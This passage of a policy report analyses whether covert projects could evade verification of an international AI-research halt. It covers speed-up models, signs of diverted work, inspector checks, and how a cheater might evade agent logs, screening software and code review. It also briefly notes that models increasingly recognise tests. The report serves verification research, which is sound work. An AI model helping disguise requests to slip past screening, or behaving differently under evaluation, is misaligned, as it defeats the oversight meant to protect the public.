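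It also assumes that the amount of work stays fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), whose formula for people working with AI is identical to Amdahl's law, points to Gustafson's law as the counterargument, since people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. A team with agents may try ten versions of an idea where it used to try one. In the paper's framework, this helps with routine work but not with the new problems that still need human thought. Even so, the example probably understates full automation's advantage when it is valuable to make many attempts that take little effort, as it was in the automated search by Si and colleagues.

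### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law leaves out another possibility. A good researcher can sometimes predict that an experiment will fail and skip it, or design one test that does the work of five. Economists allow for this by treating labor and computing as inputs that can partly replace each other. A common formula is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of research, *K* is the computing available for experiments, and *L* is research labor, whether human or artificial. The weight α measures how important experiments are at the start, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 0, extra labor is useless without more experiments. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labor helps up to a ceiling. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a lack of experiments.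 Setting σ to 0.5 gives exactly Amdahl's law, so the example above already assumes that experiments are a fairly strict limit.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as would be expected if computing and researchers are good substitutes. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

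Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. On this measure, companies kept paying for experiments despite the rising price, as if staff could not replace them. The estimate for σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

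Labor at the same companies therefore seems either able to replace experiments easily or unable to replace them at all, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would matter little, but both estimates could be wrong if the real ratio changed over time.

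Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, starts from estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy, which range from −1.2 to −0.15. If experiments and labor start with equal weight and computing stays fixed, even unlimited AI labor could make research at most 2 to 100 times as fast, depending on ρ. The estimate for American manufacturing, a ρ of −0.4, gives a maximum of about 6 times.

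Davidson thinks these limits are too strict for AI research and considers a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible. Factory data usually cover about a doubling in the ratio of workers to machines, while automation could multiply research labor by thousands. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson's preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, which would allow at least a 30-fold speed-up.

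Davidson argues against the need for very large experiments. Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This makes a σ of 0 hard to believe, although the number of researchers and the total amount of computing also grew, which could have hidden some of the harm from running fewer of these experiments.

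The table shows the 100-day project under four values of σ. Planning, coding and interpretation count as labor, and experiments count as computing, which has a weight of 30 percent.

| Speed multiplier | σ = 0 (Whitfill and Wu, large experiments) | σ = 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.83 (strict end of Davidson's range) | σ = 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, all computing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
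| People carry out AI plans | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Offline assistants | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Offline assistants, slow experiments | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The more experiments limit research, the less full automation speeds it up, and the less speed a cheater loses by avoiding full automation. If labor can easily replace experiments, full automation is 3.6 times as fast as offline assistants and about 8 times as fast as people carrying out AI plans. If labor can't replace experiments, full automation is only 1.5 times as fast as either. A government that expects AI research to depend heavily on experiments should therefore worry less about secret automation in general, but it can't count on the loss of speed to discourage cheaters from doing unlogged work.

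A cheater whose small hardware slows experiments works at half the pace of people without AI if σ is 0, but at more than twice their pace if σ is 2.58. So limiting unregistered chips slows the cheater most when experiments are hard to replace. If labor can replace them easily, good offline assistants can make up for most of the missing chips.

Recent reviews do not settle the value of σ. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on computing mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* write in a METR note (2026) that the evidence for bottlenecks, including experiments, is less than overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence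 Explosion* (2026), a more recent model, assumes that research tasks can only partly replace one another, with σ between 0 and 1. Both middle columns of the table fall within that range and are probably the best guide for now.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought that more AI labor was worth some chips it could have used for experiments. But the share may have started out tiny, so this growth doesn't show how far companies can shift chips from experiments to AI labor.

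### Could more people make up for lost speed?

A state might accept slower research in each team and hire more teams. If the teams never duplicated each other's work and each had its own chips, the state would need about 3.5 teams carrying out AI plans, or two teams with offline assistants, to match one fully automated team.

The first difficulty would be finding capable people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the major AI conferences, and up to tens of millions have some basic relevant knowledge. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter to frontier development. A large state could probably find a few hundred of them within its borders, especially if an agreement had made their old jobs illegal, but it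 might not get the best ones.

The quality of the staff could matter more than the number. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one, and their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, a project that can't get the few hundred critical people can't make up for that by hiring a few hundred average ones.

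Extra researchers also add less when they duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams that find the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm, whereas two factories doing the same thing can make twice as many goods. Some work must also happen in order, because a team can't sensibly choose its second experiment before seeing the first result, however many people it has. Researchers also have to learn what the others have found, and the number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among 100.

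It is uncertain how much these problems reduce the value of new staff. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research, and the result implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That seems too high. They warn that computing power grew quickly over the same period, so such estimates may credit better methods with gains that came from more chips.

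A much less optimistic figure comes from company spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1 percent increase in any input should raise research output by roughly 1 percent times that input's share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains this rule and cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. So 1 percent more researchers, with the same chips, would raise output by about a third of a percent. If this held for large increases, doubling the staff would make research only 1.26 times as fast.

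At that rate, a project in which people carry out AI plans would need about 41 times as many staff to match full automation, because 3.46 cubed is about 41. With offline assistants and normal experiments, it would need about 8 times as many. A project that started with 100 people would therefore need roughly 4,100 in the first case and 820 in the second. The first number is most of the technical staff at the world's top AI companies. The second is still large, but a major state could reach it.

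The rule describes small changes, so the result for a 41-fold increase is very rough. A state could do better by giving new staff their own chips, but it would then have to hide them. Extra people are therefore a plausible substitute for AI's help with code, but a poor substitute for its help with experiments.

Fully automated research could eventually far exceed what a state could match by hiring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models. Many of them would duplicate each other's work or wait for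 experiments. But even if 99 percent were useless, the remaining 200,000 would outnumber the people who attend the major AI conferences.

Agents should also be easier to coordinate than people, as Trammell notes, because they can share code and experiment records without years of training. A cheater who replaces agents with people loses this advantage too.

### The cost of secrecy

A covert project has to limit what its own staff learn and say. The usual method is to divide the work into compartments, so that each person knows only what their own task requires. This makes it harder for teams to combine their results, and makes duplicated work more likely, because a team may not hear that another has already tried its idea. Scher adds that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, but that this creates a paper trail. A project that avoids written records would lose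 some of that benefit.

Nobody seems to have measured how much secrecy slows AI research. One anecdote comes from the American atomic bomb project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos ran long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and completed three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them the purpose, they invented better methods and completed nine problems in three months. That is nine times as fast, but not all of the improvement came from lifting the secrecy, because the group had also learned to run several problems at once.

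In the 100-day example, a much smaller effect would cancel the benefit of AI plans. People carrying out those plans still spend 55 days on coding and interpretation. If secrecy makes that work take 25 percent longer, the project takes just over 100 days, so the agent's help saves no time compared with an open human team.

Offline assistants leave less human work for secrecy to slow down. If planning, coding and interpretation all take 25 percent longer, the project takes about 55.6 days instead of 50.5, which is still 1.8 times as fast as it would be with the open human team. The loss might be smaller, because a few people with good assistants may not need compartments. Everyone on a team of five can know the whole plan, and the assistants can do work that would otherwise require telling more people about the project.

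## What signs would the diverted work leave?

Inspectors who can't see the diverted research can still look for signs of it elsewhere. A logged agent may write plans that nobody seems to carry out, a laboratory may employ more researchers than its declared work needs, or a model may improve for no declared reason. Most of these signs can also have innocent explanations. The best evidence would probably come late, when a cheater wants to use a new method in a large training run and has to bring it back to monitored computers. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find covert projects, though they could expose any secret research, not just diverted work.

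### Plans with no matching run

When people carry out a logged agent's plan elsewhere, the log holds the plan but no code, run or discussion of the result. Inspectors could use software to match each plan with the code and runs that follow it. An unmatched plan shows that someone asked for research advice, but not that anyone acted on it.

False alarms would be very common because people often abandon plans. Suppose agents in one country write 10,000 permitted research plans a month, users drop 30 percent of them, and a covert project asks for another 50. Inspectors would find 3,050 unmatched plans, and only one in 61 would come from the covert project.

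A result with no matching run is much better evidence, because somebody must have run the experiment somewhere. Some cases would still be innocent, such as a student's experiment on a small lawful machine. If 1 percent of the permitted plans lead to such a result and all 50 covert plans do, inspectors would have 150 cases to investigate, and a third of them would be covert. These rates are invented, and real ones would depend heavily on how much lawful research happens on unregistered machines.

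Many AI companies already screen requests for prohibited uses, and Scher sees little difficulty in adding AI research to those uses. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every request would be much harder, and the software can misclassify requests. Scher's catalog of verification methods doesn't include matching plans to runs, so someone would have to develop and test that step.

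### Too many researchers for the declared work

A cheater who replaces agents with people needs a lot of people. In the 100-day example, matching one automated team took about 3.5 teams of people carrying out AI plans, even when every team had its own chips. Inspectors would have reason to question a company that employs 200 specialists in model training but says it only runs existing models. A project with offline assistants could be much smaller, and five people would hardly change a company's staff figures.

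The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work. Inspectors could start with published author lists. The lists for GPT-5 and five other leading models contain 2,708 names in total, though some people may appear twice and some companies publish no list.

The treaty's precedent for tracking employment is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. A similar program for AI would cause false alarms, because many lawful employers would have more AI experts than they need. A sudden change, such as 30 former training specialists joining one small firm, would probably be more informative than a high headcount.

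Inspectors could start using this sign immediately, because interviews need no new technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. But *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a state can show what a known team is doing far more easily than it can prove that no other team exists. The state may also control which employees the inspectors meet.

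### The return to large computers

A small secret data center would take years to finish a large training run, so Scher expects a cheater with one to want to use monitored clusters for the largest runs. Inspectors could examine the method used in those runs even if they never found where it was developed.

Scher proposes that anyone training a model on a monitored cluster submit all the code to inspectors. Reviewers would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The hashes and re-runs in Cankaya's design could confirm that the submitted code was the code that ran. AI reviewers could do most of the reading and report only whether the code complied, which would protect the developer's trade secrets.

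This review would close a large gap in MIRI's draft, which allows monitored training runs of up to 10^24 operations. If a covert project tripled training efficiency each year for three years, a legal run could achieve what used to take 2.7 × 10^25 operations, almost seven times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. A covert project would almost certainly progress more slowly, but even a threefold gain would make the treaty's limit much less useful.

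An unfamiliar method in the code would show that someone had done new research, and inspectors could ask for its history. Most methods are preceded by many earlier attempts. For example, the automated search by Si and colleagues needed about a hundred to find its best post-training idea. If a developer has a finished method but neither the log nor its other records show earlier attempts, the work probably happened elsewhere. This missing history would be especially important under Plan A, which allows new methods once research resumes.

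The number of false alarms would depend on how inspectors decide what was already known. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so a list drawn only from published papers would make old trade secrets look new. Scher suggests elsewhere in the catalog that companies could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audits. If every company made its first entry on the day the agreement began, inspectors could check whether a disputed method was in that entry. They would still have to settle arguments about bug fixes and methods that two groups discovered independently.

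Scher gives no error rate for this review, but inspectors could tolerate a fairly high one because large training runs are rare. If they reviewed 500 runs a year and wrongly flagged 4 percent, they would have 20 false alarms to investigate. At the same rate, reviewing 10,000 research plans a month would produce 4,800 false alarms a year.

Some improvements would be hard to recognize in the code. The best post-training idea in the search by Si and colleagues used an option the program already had, so a reviewer looking for unfamiliar code might have seen only a changed setting. Better training data can also improve a model without a new algorithm. Scher considers such improvements hard to detect, and methods for proving which data a developer used need more research.

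A cheater might also finish the work without a large run, especially in post-training, which often takes much less computation. Inspectors would then need another check, such as allowing monitored chips to run only approved models. This would keep a secretly improved model out of the big data centers. The closest precedent Scher cites is copy protection on digital films and music, which has a poor record.

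The review would also be of little use against a state with a large hidden data center. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's developers think inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a country has a million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent is 15,000, which could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about two days at 40 percent of full speed. The developers still estimate a project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, but it could do runs of this size without bringing its methods back to monitored machines.

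Scher considers the review of training code especially valuable, but it isn't ready. Programmers already use AI tools to find bugs and security flaws, and developers could adapt some of these tools to look for restricted research. They would have to prove that the review happens every time and that the reviewing AI is competent and hard to fool. The supporting infrastructure is also missing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that most of the methods they examined needed years of development. They said it would be very hard to build computing facilities that both sides trust to re-run declared work.

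### Models that improve without a declared cause

If inspectors can't see the training code, they can test the finished models. Under a halt, training methods shouldn't improve and the amount of computation shouldn't grow, so a large increase in a model's capabilities suggests that someone broke a rule. The test can't show which rule, or whether people, offline machines or a hidden data center did the work. It also requires access to the model, so it can't detect a project that hides its models.

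*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested how well combined benchmark scores reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In artificial data where the pace of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But on data with no acceleration, it reported one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the conditions. At that average rate, if one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught them all, fewer than a quarter of the accelerations it reported would be real.

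The method can also miss real changes. When Ho and colleagues applied it to actual models, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models. That speedup was just below their alarm threshold of 2.

A strict halt would make the comparison easier because inspectors would expect almost no progress instead of a steady rise. But they would have fewer new models to compare, which would make the trend harder to measure. Scores can also rise without new training if someone gives an existing model better instructions, better tools or more computing time per question.

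Inspectors might instead test a model and compare its ability with what the developer's declared computation should produce. Nobody can yet predict that ability accurately. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls each year by anywhere from nothing to 50-fold. With that much uncertainty, the same result could come from an honest developer or a cheater. Scher adds that models are getting better at recognizing tests, which makes their scores less reliable. Evaluators could run these tests now, but both Scher and Ho's team treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate rather than proof.

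### Inspectors inside the laboratory

None of these signs would reliably lead inspectors to the small computers. Scher describes a cluster of about 8 H100-equivalents as "small enough to be effectively undetectable", though the paper doesn't analyze detection at that size in detail. Scher and colleagues also accept that some dangerous research might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. Inspectors can still watch the people and organizations most likely to do such research.

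Scher's catalog contains 28 ways to check compliance. Eight are for covert projects, 12 for organizations that declare themselves high-risk, five for monitored chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Today's leading AI companies would count as high-risk. Five of those 12 checks could cover staff and small machines that an attested log does not.

| Check | What inspectors would see | Precedents Scher gives | Main difficulty |
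|---|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | The organization's daily work | Full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | Intrusive, and harder to accept than handing over records |
| Monitored work devices | What researchers do on their work computers | Monitoring software in companies and classified government offices | Oversight by outside inspectors would be new |
| Controlled workplaces | Work in secure rooms without personal devices | Rooms for classified work, and employers' checks for secret second jobs | Severe restrictions on staff |
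| Pre-registered research plans | Each project before it starts | Ethics review of research on people, and US review of drug trials | Hard to predict where research will lead |
| Records on request | Meeting notes, code changes and computing records | Declarations and records under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Weaker evidence than resident auditors provide |

Resident auditors might notice programmers writing code by hand that the company's agents would normally write. Monitoring software could detect an AI model running on a work laptop. Controlled workplaces would also keep personal laptops out. Scher sees them as an addition for governments that don't think monitoring devices is enough.

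Pre-registration mainly prevents accidental violations, but it would also make unmatched plans easier to interpret. If a plan belongs to a registered project, the researchers may have abandoned it. If nobody registered the project, inspectors can ask why. Scher notes that registration removes some excuses, because a violation must then come from either a reviewer's mistake or someone who avoided registration. Existing reviews of medical research are slow, but Scher thinks automation could make AI reviews much faster.

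Scher doesn't estimate false-alarm rates for any of these checks. Requesting records would probably cause the fewest false alarms, because inspectors would usually do so after something else had raised suspicion. Monitoring every work device would cause many more, since permitted and restricted research use much of the same code. Governments could introduce auditors and record-keeping rules with little new technology, while reliable screening of researchers' files would take more work.

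All five checks depend on the organization having declared itself. For undeclared sites, Scher suggests international search warrants, which could uncover researchers' written notes. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, but no country has used that right.

### The dispute over monitoring people

A log can't record someone reading a printed plan, discussing it with a colleague and writing the code at home, which is the argument for monitoring people. Scher and colleagues think there are few enough top researchers to make tracking many of them feasible, but *Verification for International AI Governance* calls monitoring relevant people "likely infeasible". Scher is one of its 27 authors, though they don't all endorse every claim.

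The two positions are closer than they seem. *Verification for International AI Governance* asks whether a state could prove to a rival that it has no hidden research staff, and personnel checks probably can't prove that. Scher is looking for many imperfect checks that together make cheating riskier. Monitoring could catch some violators without proving that everyone else was innocent.

The objections to monitoring people would remain even if it worked well. Scher warns that governments could misuse it for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage permitted work by applying the rules badly. A false accusation could also be terrible for the person involved. Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe, and they raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

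Scher and colleagues report that US arms-export rules restricted private work on encryption until 1996, and that the government put secrecy orders on hundreds of related patents. They cite these rules as legal precedents for restricting AI research. But encryption now protects much of what people do online, so the same history is a reason to worry that restricting AI research could hold back useful work.

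American law would make some controls on people difficult. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too. If the government classified such research to stop its release, courts would presume the restriction unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. AI systems have no speech rights, which is one reason Scher expects fewer objections to monitoring them.

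The legal difference is less clear when a person uses an AI system to write something. Mark and Scher think the law would probably protect that text because the model is the person's tool. An agent running experiments by itself in a company's data center is therefore a legally safer target for monitoring than a researcher's conversation with a chatbot. Their analysis deals mainly with limits on releasing research and models, so it doesn't settle how far a government could go in monitoring researchers.

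Monitoring AI systems may itself greatly reduce people's privacy. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project argues that if people use AI for business, engineering and politics, a government that can read every request can watch almost everything that matters. Plan A would let some consumer conversations go unrecorded, but the critic points out that it limits fully private use to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and has no strong way to make governments respect that privacy. A member of the plan's team replied that Plan A could work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be even more dangerous under most alternatives.

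Cankaya's design would reduce this loss of privacy by giving inspectors hashes and verdicts instead of the text. Software must still read some of the content to screen for restricted research, so the privacy advantage over monitoring people is partial. It is largest for agents that do a company's research without anyone typing private thoughts into them.

People would object more to inspections that cover more homes and personal devices. A few hundred researchers at declared companies might accept monitored work computers, as people with access to classified information already do. Inspecting the personal laptops of tens of thousands of researchers would be far harder to justify, yet any of those laptops could hold a small offline system.

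## Does the slowdown remove the reason to cheat?

An agreement can survive a few hidden laptops if their owners' research changes nothing before other countries can respond. Whether the slowdown deters a cheater depends mostly on how much restricted research rivals are still doing. If they have stopped completely, even a slow covert project pulls ahead. If they can continue at a human pace, the slowdown removes most of the gain for a cheater with poor hardware, but much less of it for a cheater with good offline assistants.

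### Detection in time to respond

Arms control experts don't expect inspectors to catch everything. Paul Nitze, who negotiated a missile treaty with the Soviet Union for the United States in the 1980s, considered verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes this definition. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, concluded in 1985 that only this standard could keep a verification system workable.

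Nuclear inspectors have put numbers on the idea. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, defines a *significant quantity* of material as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. *Detection time* is the maximum time allowed between someone diverting the material and inspectors noticing. In 1977 the agency's advisers proposed values for both, and for the chances of detection and false alarm, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency accepted them as planning guidelines, not as requirements.

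For AI research, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be a lead so large that other countries could no longer respond to it. Nobody has agreed on how many months or years that is, and science alone can't settle it. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

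Covert AI research is also harder to undo than most treaty violations. Inspectors can seize hidden plutonium, but they can't make 20 people forget a training method. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) proposes three tests of whether a treaty is verifiable, one of which is whether timely remedies could reverse the damage from a violation. A treaty could easily fail that test if the violation is a covert AI project. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

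Governments then have to act on what the inspectors find. The arms control specialist Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples.

### When does cheating pay?

Game theorists study this problem with *inspection games*, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides how hard to look. If nobody cheats, inspectors are tempted to save money by looking less, but if they look too little, cheating becomes worthwhile. They therefore have to look just hard enough that a cheater expects to lose.

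Suppose *p* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheater in time, *G* is the gain if they don't, and *L* is the loss if they do. Cheating pays if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

A 20 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk if the penalty is four times the gain, but the chance must be 90 percent if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance over its rivals might see the gain as larger still.

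MIRI distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens a cheater with severe consequences, from deterrence by denial, which keeps the cheater's project from succeeding. Slowing a covert project is a form of denial because the project can achieve less in a given time and inspectors have longer to find it.

Fear of AI would also affect whether countries cheat. MIRI expects that leaders who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone would be willing to destroy another country's AI infrastructure to prevent it. Such leaders should also see little to gain from building it themselves. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side has its own reasons to keep. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan similarly argues that if both countries feared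 AI more, they would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it. Another commenter replies that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

Both commenters could be right about different governments. The ones that doubt the danger have the most to gain from cheating, so an agreement can't rely on fear of AI to deter them.

### What a cheater gains over a rival who complies

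In the 100-day example, offline assistants make research 1.98 times as fast as people without AI, or 1.24 times if small hardware slows the experiments. Dropping to 1.24 from 4 times as fast with full automation doesn't by itself remove the reason to cheat, because a rival who complies doesn't get full automation either, and the cheater's lead depends on how fast that rival is moving.

Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance of discovering a covert project each year, so the project lasts five years on average. If human-pace research is legal, a rival makes five years of progress in that time, and the cheater makes 6.2 or 9.9. If the agreement halts all restricted research, the rival makes no progress, and the cheater's lead is the full 6.2 or 9.9 years. The table gives the cheater's average lead, in years of human-pace progress, for three detection rates.

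| Yearly chance of detection | Average duration | Human pace legal, slow experiments (1.24) | Human pace legal, normal experiments (1.98) | Full halt, slow experiments (1.24) | Full halt, normal experiments (1.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 2.4 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| 20% | 5 years | 1.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

These numbers are only an illustration. The multipliers come from an invented project, and nobody knows how often inspectors would find a real project.

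Under a full halt, people working in secret without AI would build a five-year lead in five years if they had ordinary hardware. Offline assistants with slow experiments would add only 1.2 years to that. Keeping AI away from cheaters therefore can't make a halt safe by itself. If human-pace research is legal, people without AI gain nothing by working in secret, and any lead cheaters get comes entirely from the AI.

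Better detection reduces the cheater's lead in every column, but a halt needs much better detection to keep the lead equally small. With a 50 percent yearly chance of detection, a cheater with slow experiments still gets 2.5 years ahead under a halt, about the same lead as with a 10 percent chance when human-pace research is legal.

The average hides a wide spread. At 20 percent a year, inspectors would find about half of all projects within a little over three years, but a third would last more than five years and one in nine more than ten. If other countries could still respond to any lead below five years, what matters is how many projects reach five years before inspectors find them:

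| Cheater's situation | Time needed for a five-year lead | Chance of getting there undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Human pace legal, slow experiments | 21 years | 1% |
| Human pace legal, normal experiments | 5.1 years | 32% |
| Full halt, slow experiments | 4.0 years | 41% |
| Full halt, normal experiments | 2.5 years | 57% |

If the penalty is as large as the gain, only the last of these projects is worth the risk. If the gain is twice the penalty, a project needs a better than one-in-three chance of success, so both projects under a halt are worth trying. The project with normal experiments under a human-pace rule falls just short of that threshold. The slowdown strongly deters only a cheater whose experiments are slow and whose rivals are still making progress.

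All these figures assume a covert project as large as the rival's whole research effort, and few could be that large. If a project had a tenth of the researchers and made a tenth of the progress, its average lead under a halt would be about one year instead of 9.9. Progress probably grows more slowly than the number of researchers, so a small project would lose less than this. Small projects are also harder to find. If the yearly chance of detection fell from 20 to 5 percent, the same small project would last 20 years on average and get about four years ahead.

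Plan A is close to the human-pace case, because it would keep AI progress nearer to its historical speed once research resumes. But much of that progress would come from adding declared chips, which a covert project can't do. Plan A's developers therefore expect a covert project to fall behind the legal ones, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

### Plan A's estimate for a hidden data center

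In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the AI Futures Project assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. The forecasters regard computing power as a main driver of progress, so they expect the covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

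We can roughly reproduce that estimate. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions published the day after the scenario, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing makes an intelligence explosion 6 times slower. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone replying for the team said a covert project would have about 30 times less computing than the leading companies had before the deal. If each tenfold cut has the same effect, a 30-fold cut makes the explosion about 14 times slower. The scenario's pause begins in 2030, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, so the covert project would need about 14 years, until about 2044.

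The team's 80 percent range for the effect of a tenfold cut is 3.5 to 8, which means the same project would take 6 to 22 years. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable central guess, but six years would be well within the life of the deal.

The team estimates about a 10 percent chance that a covert project reaches AI as good as the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It acknowledges that its members' intuitions about covert projects differed and that substantial uncertainty remains. Most of the uncertainty about how much a lack of computing slows progress comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

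The number of hidden chips is uncertain too. According to the plan's supplement, as quoted by a commenter, a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as in the scenario's cheating branch. The team replied that this number doesn't yet allow for inspectors finding some of the chips later. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 would escape monitoring. It expects that number to shrink as chips wear out, though it knows of no good estimate of how long they last.

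All of these projects are far larger than a set of laptops. A hundred gaming desktops have the capacity of about 20 H100s, so the project in the scenario is 25,000 times larger. If a hidden data center would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, a hundred desktops could not produce one alone in any reasonable time. They could still contribute to one by finding methods that let a hidden data center do more with its chips.

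People who carry out a logged agent's plans could also help a covert project. The team expects covert projects to be slow partly because inspectors would monitor the best legal AI systems, which would make it very hard for those projects to use them for research. If a cheater could disguise requests well enough to get plans past the screening software, the hidden data center would have better advice than the team assumes.

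### Algorithms that need fewer chips

A covert project's shortage of chips would matter less if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. The commenter would therefore restrict what researchers can publish and tell each other, instead of relying on limits on giant data centers. Under Plan A's research transparency, a covert project could use anything found by researchers working legally.

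The plan's team considers such a breakthrough unlikely. When it gave the 10 percent estimate, it argued that large advances that need far less than frontier computing power have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The team also saw no reason why Plan A would speed up the search for such designs.

Past progress mostly supports the team's view of sudden jumps. Suppose a project had a thirtieth of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal. Even a secret discovery as large as the transformer, which cut the computing needed sevenfold, would leave it about four times short of those companies. But a series of smaller discoveries could have the same effect as one large one, and by MIRI's count, a ban on unregistered clusters above 16 H100s would have blocked only a third of the methods on Barnett's list.

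Plan A is meant to limit this problem by getting most progress from more chips rather than better algorithms. The team would also like companies to look for *scale-dependent* algorithms, which work well in large data centers but not in small ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains grew with scale, there may be many to find. But a covert project with 500,000 chips could still benefit from some algorithms that would be useless on a laptop.

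### Findings saved for a collapse

A cheater could save its discoveries until the agreement ends. A small team could work on new training methods for years and test them only on offline machines. It would never need to bring an unfamiliar method back to a monitored data center, so it would avoid the check inspectors are most likely to rely on.

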